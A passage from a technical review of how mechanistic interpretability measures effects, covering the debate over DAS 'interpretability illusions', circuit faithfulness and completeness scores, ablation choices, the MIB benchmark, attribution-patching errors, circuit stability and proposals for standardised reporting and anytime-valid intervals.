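Makelov and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2023. A direction can combine a "disconnected" part, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, with a "dormant" part, which could affect the output but never varies on real prompts. When the combined direction is patched, the difference in the disconnected part activates the dormant part.

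Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two coordinate axes. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch succeeds completely without changing the third number, the only one that normally carries the signal to the output.

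They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The direction in the layer-8 MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7% (see the section on output scales), but by only 13.5% after they removed its disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP activation gave −8%, meaning the logit difference rose slightly. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it doubtful that such a direction reflects something the model learned.

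In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and describe these effects as facts about distributed representations. They make three main objections.

Wu and colleagues first argue that the test for illusions also classifies good explanations as illusions. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is the third number alone, but when they remove its disconnected part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining vector shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. They say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss worse, which is wrong for this example. However, the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because the toy network's output depends on its hidden state along only one direction.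 So they are right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though it can still be informative for a real MLP, which has hundreds of output dimensions.

They also object to the score. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model whose probability for the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50% on the fractional measure, but this happens because the starting logit difference, which is the denominator, is very small. On the IOI task the average logit difference is about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is typically a shift of about 1.6, which is not negligible.

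Their third objection concerns a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just encode "return the other answer". The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

### Which explanation fits the excess?

Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggested a third account, that a trained map between a model's states and a hypothesis may learn the task itself. They observed that such a map can score higher than the model's own accuracy. The three accounts and Tanyel and Ayvaz's lead us to expect different results.

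Dormant pathways don't seem to explain all of the excess, because it also appears where the whole state has a large effect. Just before the output, the whole-state effect is as large as the total, and DAS still exceeds it. On the IOI task, a residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream at that point. DAS also had an effect at 4,300 of the 18,221 places inside the six smaller models where whole-state patching had no significant positive one, but most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total. Dormant pathways look like the extreme case of the geometry above. When Δ and w are perpendicular, the whole state has no effect, but a direction halfway between them does.

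If overfitting caused the excess, as Wu and colleagues suspect for the factual-recall directions, the excess should disappear on new prompts. It persisted on held-out IOI templates in all 13 models tested. It often disappeared when the test sentences used a different grammatical construction or sentiment template, mostly because no single direction could then be shown to exceed the total effect.

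If the map learned the task, a more flexible map should learn it more easily. On tasks with two answers, copying 64 trained directions had almost the same effect as copying one. In most models, the median ratio across tasks was 0.97 to 1.00. Using squared error also removed most of the excess over the whole state, without changing the kind of map. More flexible, nonlinear maps may still learn the task, but DAS can score higher than the whole state without them.

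A second feature may also counteract the first and make the whole-state effect too small. For example, CausalGym's agreement tasks often change the noun as well as its number, as from "senators" to "minister". With pairs that changed only the number, the DAS effect still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

The evidence suggests that the network's geometry allows a learned direction to score higher than the whole state, and that the training objective favours directions that do. This evidence is strongest just before the output. Inside the network, the linear approximation is less reliable, and DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention.

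None of this settles whether the excess is an illusion. Whole-state patching measures a net effect, so two real signals of +3 and −3 in the same state would cancel to zero. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP they studied might contain such a pair, but find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would. Wu and colleagues would welcome a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. Both sides can accept that the network doesn't produce the excess when it runs normally on these prompts.

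### Why accuracy hides the excess

Interchange intervention accuracy only records whether the patched model gives the intended answer. In the two-answer running example, a trained direction with three times the total effect would take the log odds from −4 to +20, far past the clean run's +4. These are the recoveries on different scales:

| Metric | Whole state | Trained direction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 100% | 300% |
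| Probability | 100% | 102% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 100% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |

Probability nearly hides the excess, accuracy hides it completely, and KL divergence again treats it as a small error.

Accuracy can show that a learned direction outscores the whole state if the whole-state patch fails on some prompts. In the IOI experiment by Makelov and colleagues, patching the residual-stream direction changed the answer in 74.8% of cases, and patching the whole residual stream changed it in 54.8%. But of the 1,103 cases in which DAS exceeded the total effect in log odds, Tanyel and Ayvaz found significantly higher accuracy in only 555. In 317 cases, both patches got every test pair right, so a benchmark that scores only accuracy would rate them as equal.

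### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, with an interval. Some places matter only in combination, so also measure what the place adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect. Choose the combination on the training prompts.
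2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval of the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the trained direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

In every case, they also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, plus the runs that choose the combination. For the movie review, it gives these results, with effects as multiples of the total:

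| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Share removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | Not meaningful | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The ratio can be large just because its denominator is small. It is nearly three times as large for "cherished" as for the last state, although the excess is smaller (0.76 times the total effect, against 1.98). Papers should therefore report both effects beside the ratio.

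A ratio of 1 or less doesn't validate a direction either. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, patching through the dormant pathway changes the output from 1 to 5, as patching the whole state does. The dormant-pathway patch would pass the check with a ratio of 1, even though it bypasses the only number that normally carries the signal.

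## Scores for whole circuits

A patch tests one place in a model, while a circuit is a larger claim that a particular set of components and connections carries out a task. Researchers usually test this claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model still does the task. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness and calculate it in several ways.

### Four formulas for faithfulness

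Let m(M) be the average output metric of the full model, m(C) the average when only the circuit is intact, and m(∅) the average when the researcher has ablated every component (the "empty circuit"). The common versions are:

- **Share kept:** m(C) / m(M). Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Gap:** |m(C) − m(M)|. This is Wang and colleagues' formal definition. For a logit difference of 3.56, keeping 87% leaves a gap of about 0.46.
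- **Share above the empty circuit:** (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).
- **KL divergence** of the circuit's output from the full model's.

In the running example, the full model has log odds of +4. If ablation inserts activations from the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit has log odds of −4. Two imaginary circuits, A and B, then score as follows:

| | Log odds | Share kept | Gap | Share above the empty circuit | KL divergence |
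|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty circuit | −4 | −100% | 8 | 0% | 3.86 |
| Circuit A | +3 | 75% | 1 | 87.5% | 0.012 |
| Full model | +4 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit B | +6 | 150% | 2 | 125% | 0.020 |

Circuit A is closer to the model by the gap and by KL divergence. Circuit B is better on both shares if a higher percentage counts as better. A circuit can score higher than the model if it leaves out components that lower the score. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This rule has no upper limit, so it would accept circuit B, though the paper leaves values above 100% unclipped so that readers can see them.

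The two shares agree for every circuit only if the empty circuit scores zero, which depends on the ablation. Replacing activations with those from a prompt with the opposite answer makes the score negative, while replacing them with their averages over balanced prompts should bring it close to zero.

Recent papers differ even when they use the same formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the share above the empty circuit, with mean ablation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does too, but its metric is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. Its zero point is also misplaced, because the baseline run ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons, while the circuit run ablates only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. A circuit with no neurons in those layers would still have its attention heads and earlier MLP neurons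 intact, so it could score well above 0%.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A circuit can be faithful even though the model doesn't need it, because other components may be able to do the same job. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore also ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model intact. They call the resulting score "kill":

kill(C) = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

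The formulas imply that a circuit's faithfulness is 1 minus the kill score of everything outside it. If the circuit and the rest of the model contributed independently, the circuit's faithfulness would equal its own kill score. Any difference between these two scores comes from interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model.

A circuit's kill score and faithfulness can differ widely even with the same prompts, metric and ablation. In the earlier experiment from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating the IOI circuit reduced the logit difference by 4.75, ablating the other heads reduced it by 1.44, and ablating all heads reduced it by 3.68. The circuit's kill score is 4.75 / 3.68, or 129%, and its faithfulness is 1 − 1.44 / 3.68, or 61%.

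A high kill score may also mean that the intervention has broken something the model needs for every task. The "net" score in *Slaying the Hydra* therefore subtracts the circuit's average kill score on other tasks, so a circuit with 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.5 on the others gets 0.4. The net score depends on which other tasks the researcher includes. The paper's control tasks include induction, so the IOI circuit loses points for its induction heads, which serve both tasks.

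Wang and colleagues had a stricter requirement, completeness. If a researcher removes the same components K from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike, whatever K is:

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)| should be small.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván analyse these definitions and give an example. Component A does half of a task, and B1 does the other half while suppressing a backup, B2. The circuit of A and B1 is faithful but incomplete, because removing B1 damages the circuit while the full model switches to B2. They also point out that K can be empty, which reduces the formula to the gap, so any unfaithful circuit is also incomplete. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses "completeness" differently, for the score that remains after ablating the circuit, where 0 is ideal.

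### What happened to the IOI circuit's 87%

In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested how much a published faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. They describe an ablation by six choices, which the table shows for the IOI circuit and for ACDC, an automated method that removes connections that barely affect the output.

| Choice | Options | IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, MLPs, neurons or learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
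| Type of component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or a value from another prompt | Mean | Value from a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified | All |
| Direction | Remove clean activations or restore them | Remove | Remove |
| What to change | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside | Everything outside |

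A node is a component such as a head, and an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. When a researcher ablates nodes, a head inside the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections, including those that aren't part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. No two of the seven studies mentioned in the first section match on all six choices, so each study's scores come from a different test.

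Miller and colleagues then changed the method for the IOI circuit and found that:

- ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially
- inserting activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered it, although the drop was not statistically significant for edges
- ablating at all token positions, not just where the circuit specifies, lowered it
- calculating the averages from more prompts raised it
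- prompts that begin with the repeated name ("John and Mary … John") scored higher than prompts that begin with the other name
- averaging the percentages of individual prompts, instead of dividing one average by another, raised it substantially

Depending on the combination, the score went above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means that the isolated circuit ranks the wrong name above the correct one. Ablating edges at the specified positions gave a median well over 100%, which is the most troubling result because this test matches the published hypothesis most closely.

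Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on them is close to zero. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few near-zero denominators can't explain. The circuit therefore matches the model much better on average than on individual prompts.

Two other published circuits were just as sensitive. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. Its score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues kept only the token positions that the circuit specifies, which suggests that the model does important work elsewhere. A third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With activations from another athlete's prompt, its accuracy fell to 0%, the same as for the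 empty circuit. With averages, even the empty circuit gets about 33%, because it guesses among three sports. (The original researchers wanted to locate factual recall, not to find a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute them.)

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric. Their main evidence is one of the compiled Tracr models mentioned earlier, whose correct circuit should be beyond dispute. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection runs from the input to an attention head, and the head uses it only for each character's position.

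If a researcher replaces this connection's signal with its value from another input, nothing changes, because the signal for a given position is the same in every input. By this test, the connection isn't part of the circuit. If the researcher instead sets the signal to zero, the head loses the position information and the model fails, so the connection counts as part of the circuit.

This ambiguity had already affected an evaluation of circuit-finding methods. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, tested it and two other methods against a reference circuit defined by zero ablation. But all three methods replaced activations with those from other inputs, or approximated doing so, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the methods' ablation and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.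 ACDC already worked on edges, so its improvement came only from the new reference circuit.

The example supports the conclusion. Both circuits are correct, and choosing between them means deciding whether working out positions belongs to the task. For IOI, the equivalent question is whether the circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name. But the type of ablation alone doesn't settle this, because averages over IOI prompts preserve the information that a name comes next, whereas averages over ordinary text would remove much of it, as zero ablation does. The information that the ablation removes defines the task, and for mean ablation this depends on the reference set.

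The conclusion also doesn't justify every change in the score. Using more prompts for an average, or averaging in a different order, doesn't change what the circuit has to do. Testing an edge circuit by ablating nodes doesn't match the claim, and Miller and colleagues recommend against it.

### The worst prompts

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in three published circuits. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit on all million pairs:

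| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI case, the model completes "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer is "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Six of the ten worst cases involve a romantic object, but this is weak evidence because four of the six share one clean prompt and the remaining four cases involve a basketball. The docstring failures are clearer evidence that the circuit is missing something. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases share a corrupted prompt with a parameter called "file", which the circuit often predicts although it doesn't occur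 in the clean prompt.

The test is harsher than the original evaluations. The original IOI pairs differed only in the names, whereas these pairs can also differ in the place and the object, so more of the signal from outside the circuit is wrong. The comparison between tasks also lacks the divergence of the empty circuit as a baseline, so readers can't tell how much of a high value comes from the distance between the prompts. For example, the greater-than circuit does worst when the clean year ends in 94 and the corrupted one in 01, because the two prompts allow very different sets of answers. Yet its top answer matches the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

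The size of the divergences is also puzzling. In two of the ten worst IOI cases, the right name is still the circuit's top answer, yet the published divergence is above 13. GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's top answer must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. The right name can therefore contribute at most about 10.8 to the divergence, and probably contributes far less, judging by the published logits. The rest would have to come from tokens to which the full model assigns low probability. The examples of wrong answers are therefore more informative than the size of the divergences.

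A maximum also tends to grow with the number of prompts, so percentiles are easier to compare between studies. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. Their own million pairs are not independent, because the pairs reuse the same prompts.

Averages can also hide differences between types of sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 separately for each order of the names, keeping 5% of the edges. These are the faithfulness scores:

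| Circuit found on prompts that | Tested on prompts that begin with the repeated name | Tested on prompts that begin with the other name |
|---|---|---|
| begin with the repeated name | 0.12 | −0.25 |
| begin with the other name | 0.20 | −0.12 |

Both circuits score better on prompts that begin with the repeated name, as Miller and colleagues found for the original circuit. The choice of test prompts affects the scores more here than the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. The circuit from the bottom row scores better than the one from the top row in every column.

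### A shared benchmark

One way to make scores comparable is for everyone to run the same test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark with four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It covers GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, the metric is the logit difference, and the score is the share above the empty circuit. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

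MIB compares methods for finding circuits, not single circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR therefore favours circuits that exceed the model, while CMD counts any excess as an error. If f were 0.8 for half of the sizes and 1.2 for the other half, CPR would be a perfect-looking 1.0 and CMD would be 0.2.

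Mueller and colleagues found that methods based on gradients did best overall. These are some of the CMD scores, along with a test on a small model trained to contain a known circuit:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | 0.28 |
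| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the clean and corrupted states. Its version for inputs had the best average. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the known circuit above a random edge outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

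Exact patching doesn't always score best. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer prompts, since it is slow, or because it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Counterfactual values usually score better than mean values on CMD, as expected when the test also uses counterfactual values, but mean values scored slightly better on the known circuit.

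#### What the benchmark leaves open

If one method beats another on MIB, the difference can't come from the prompts, the counterfactuals or the formula, which makes this comparison better than one between numbers from separate papers. But Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual and the metric partly define the task. For instance, if the altered IOI prompt contains a random new name, the circuit only has to rank the right name above that one.

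The scores also depend little on small circuits, although finding them is the goal. *Slaying the Hydra* points out that both integrals weight circuit size linearly. With MIB's ten sizes and its rule for approximating the area, the circuit with half of all edges has a weight of 0.4 and the one with 1% of edges has 0.0075, about 53 times less. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 5% and everything at larger sizes would get a CMD of only 0.07, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits.

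A separate experiment suggests that this could matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searched for circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. In the four larger models, ACDC kept about 3% to 12% of the edges and recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. A good score on MIB doesn't guarantee good small circuits, but these results don't contradict MIB's, because the task and metric differ and MIB's published comparison doesn't include ACDC.

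*Slaying the Hydra* proposes measuring the area on a logarithmic scale of circuit size, which gives small circuits more weight. It also introduces a method that searches for whole sets of heads instead of ranking them by their separate effects. On MIB's public test data, this method beat Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits in CMD, kill and net. CPR is not among these scores. It favours overshooting, and Matryoshka Attribution's circuits overshoot considerably on IOI in GPT-2.

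### Errors from gradients

Methods such as EAP save time by not running most of the patches. Suppose a patch changes a component's activation from a to a + δ. Attribution patching estimates the effect on the metric by multiplying δ by the gradient g, the slope of the metric at a:

estimated effect = g · δ.

The approximation is exact only if the metric is a linear function of the activation. In the running example, a patch raises the log odds from −4 to −2. If the log odds are linear in the activation, the estimate of this change is exact. The estimate of the change in probability is not, because the slope of the probability at −4 is 0.0177 per unit of log odds, which gives an estimate of 0.035 when the true effect is 0.101. The choice of output metric therefore also affects how accurate the approximation is.

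Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, this adds 0.034 and brings the estimate to 0.069. Dividing the correction by the original estimate gives a warning signal. Here the ratio is 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.3 that they use to flag an estimate.

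The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. This is why earlier corrections based on the component alone don't work well.

They compared the estimates with exact patching for the five heads that had the largest true effects. The errors below are percentages of the range of true effects, and the last column splits the patch into five smaller steps, each with its own correction:

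| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well for IOI in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single correction increases the error because the patch is too large for the approximation. All these results use the log probability of the correct token, so the errors may differ for a logit difference.

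Such errors can change which heads end up in a circuit. One GPT-2 head that helps detect the repeated name ranks 7th by its true effect on IOI but 27th by the gradient estimate, which is 4.4 times too small. The correction moves it to 12th.

### Different circuits from the same model

Exact effects still vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and when the effects were estimated with EAP instead, it often exceeded the mean.

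They take this as a sign that circuits from a single dataset are unreliable, but the average can be precise even when scores vary widely between prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is only 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation is as large as the mean. The cut-off is a larger problem, because when many edges have similar scores, small errors determine which of them are included in the circuit.

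Méloux and colleagues measured this by resampling the prompts 100 times and searching for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. When they generated new datasets instead of resampling, it was 0.79. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, so it probably exaggerates the instability somewhat.

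Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one IOI circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit. But these circuits have just nine and six edges, so at that index they share one edge. Both are also poor matches for the full model, disagreeing with it on about 69% and 69–82% of prompts respectively, so their low overlap doesn't show that good circuits would be equally unstable.

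Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits that work better and asked whether circuits with different edges use different mechanisms. The task is to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. They divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of the five models, which produced 75 circuits.

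The circuits looked specialised for particular bands mostly because of the search itself. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, compared with only 0.39 for two circuits from the same band. The researchers then took the edges common to all conditions and added the edges found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common edges alone had lost.

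Testing a circuit by its nodes rather than its edges can hide how much is missing from it. In the largest model, the edges common to all conditions gave an accuracy of about 0.12. When every component in this core kept all its outgoing connections, as in node-level tests, accuracy rose by 0.85. In the smallest model, it rose by 0.22. This core was deliberately incomplete, so these increases don't measure how much node-level testing inflates the score of a typical published circuit.

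Differences between circuits are not always noise. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components. The same search and transfer tests then found differences both in the circuits and in what they did.

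## Proposals for standard reporting

Mechanistic interpretability has no agreed system for auditing experiments, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. To remedy this, some researchers recommend particular choices, and others ask authors to disclose whatever choices they made.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps as the counterfactual and logit difference as the metric. If everyone adopted these defaults, papers would no longer disagree because they used different counterfactuals or metrics. But two papers could still disagree because one used denoising and the other noising.

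Heimersheim and Nanda advise reporting several metrics side by side. This takes almost no extra work, since one set of runs yields them all, and it shows whether a finding depends on the output scale. Miller and colleagues want exact descriptions of the ablation so that another team can repeat the test. A full description also shows readers when two tests differ, though it doesn't make them comparable.

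### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, are less concerned with the size of an effect than with what it proves. A measured effect shows that the output changed after an intervention. It supports a proposed mechanism only under further conditions, which they call identification assumptions. For activation patching they list three:

- the components in the proposed circuit account for all the causal pathways
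- the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway
- the output metric reflects the property of interest

Under one proposal, authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and which identification strategy supports it. The main text would have a numbered section of assumptions. For each core assumption, authors would provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions change if it fails.

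To show that this is not current practice, Lin and Liu audited ten papers, which they chose deliberately to cover several methods. One person coded each paper on four questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What does the abstract claim? | An explicit causal claim with its basis: 0. Explicit without its basis: 2. Implicit: 8 |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | In a dedicated section: 0. Partly: 6. No: 4 |
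| Is there a test that could falsify the claim? | Yes: 0. Only a sensitivity analysis: 3. No: 7 |
| Does a validation score, such as faithfulness, take the place of stated assumptions? | Yes: 5. Partly: 3. No: 2 |

The two papers with a "no" on the last question are both critiques of method, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

A larger audit of 30 papers provides limited evidence. Two people coded the papers from titles, abstracts and basic metadata. Lin and Liu stress that none of the 30 has a dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract can't show whether the paper has one. The coders' ratings of how far authors had disclosed their assumptions also matched for only 57% of the papers. The number of papers that substitute a validation score for assumptions is 19 or 26, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved.

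In their audit, Lin and Liu are also somewhat harsh on the IOI paper. They criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit contains all the relevant pathways, but the paper's completeness criterion addresses much the same question.

Lin and Liu's proposal would help readers judge causal claims. It would do less to help them compare effects, because a paper could list every assumption and still not say whether its recovery is a ratio of means or a mean of ratios. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

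### A record that others can recompute

Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

One proposal is an online platform where researchers would continuously review published work and turn what they learn into guidelines. The most useful part for effect measures is that authors would publish their intervention operators, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code. A structured format would let an auditor recompute the same statistics. The community would maintain the rules, a schema would express them as defined tests and metrics, and software would check submitted results against the schema.

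Most of what these proposals call for doesn't exist yet. Lan and colleagues have built a small tool that uses a language model to check written explanations of circuits against ten guidelines, and a toy explanation of an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit met eight of them. The tool looks for evidence in the text, so it wouldn't detect a wrong number.

They also describe an invented audit of a medical model that labels patient descriptions as urgent or not. The original study measured patching effects using the probability of "urgent". The auditors recompute the effects as logit differences between the two labels, find that several components now have negligible or negative effects, and reject the study's central claim.

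Rejection seems too strong. If the two labels held all the probability, both measures would move in the same direction on every prompt, so the disagreement must involve other tokens. A component that moves probability from irrelevant words to "urgent" makes the model output "urgent" more often without favouring one label over the other. Whether that matters depends on how the hospital uses the output. The example is a good argument for publishing outputs that others can recompute, but it gives little reason to treat one metric as correct.

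### Intervals that allow early stopping

Researchers often look at their results after 100 prompts, again after 500, and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval is not valid when used this way, because each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks.

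The researcher first declares what the number estimates: the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. The next step is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with 95% probability all contain the true average. In the simplest version, the interval after n prompts may be wrong with probability

δ(n) = 6δ / (π²n²).

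These probabilities add up to δ, here 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of limited scores, then gives the interval a half-width of

√( ln(2/δ(n)) / (2n) ).

After 2,000 prompts the width is 0.070. If the researcher had fixed the number of prompts in advance, the same inequality would give 0.030, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

A second version is much cheaper when the scores vary little. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be above or below a candidate average m. After n prompts the gambler has

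K(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where Y is the score on each prompt and λ is the bet, which may depend only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, no strategy can expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore keeps every value of m against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

Asiaee tested both versions on sets of heads for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The table shows how many prompt pairs it took to establish that the average recovery was at least 90% or 95%:

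| Heads restored | Average recovery | At least 90%, Hoeffding | At least 90%, betting | At least 95%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The total of 102 prompt pairs is close to the minimum for this method. Bets are limited to ½, so if every score were 0.972, the money bet against 0.90 would grow by at most 3.6% per pair and reach 20 units after 85 pairs. Each pair requires a clean, a corrupted and a patched run, so betting takes 306 runs and Hoeffding takes 5,625.

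Asiaee clips each pair's recovery to between 0 and 1 before averaging. The interval is precise, but it applies to a clipped mean of ratios, which readers can't convert into the ratio of means.

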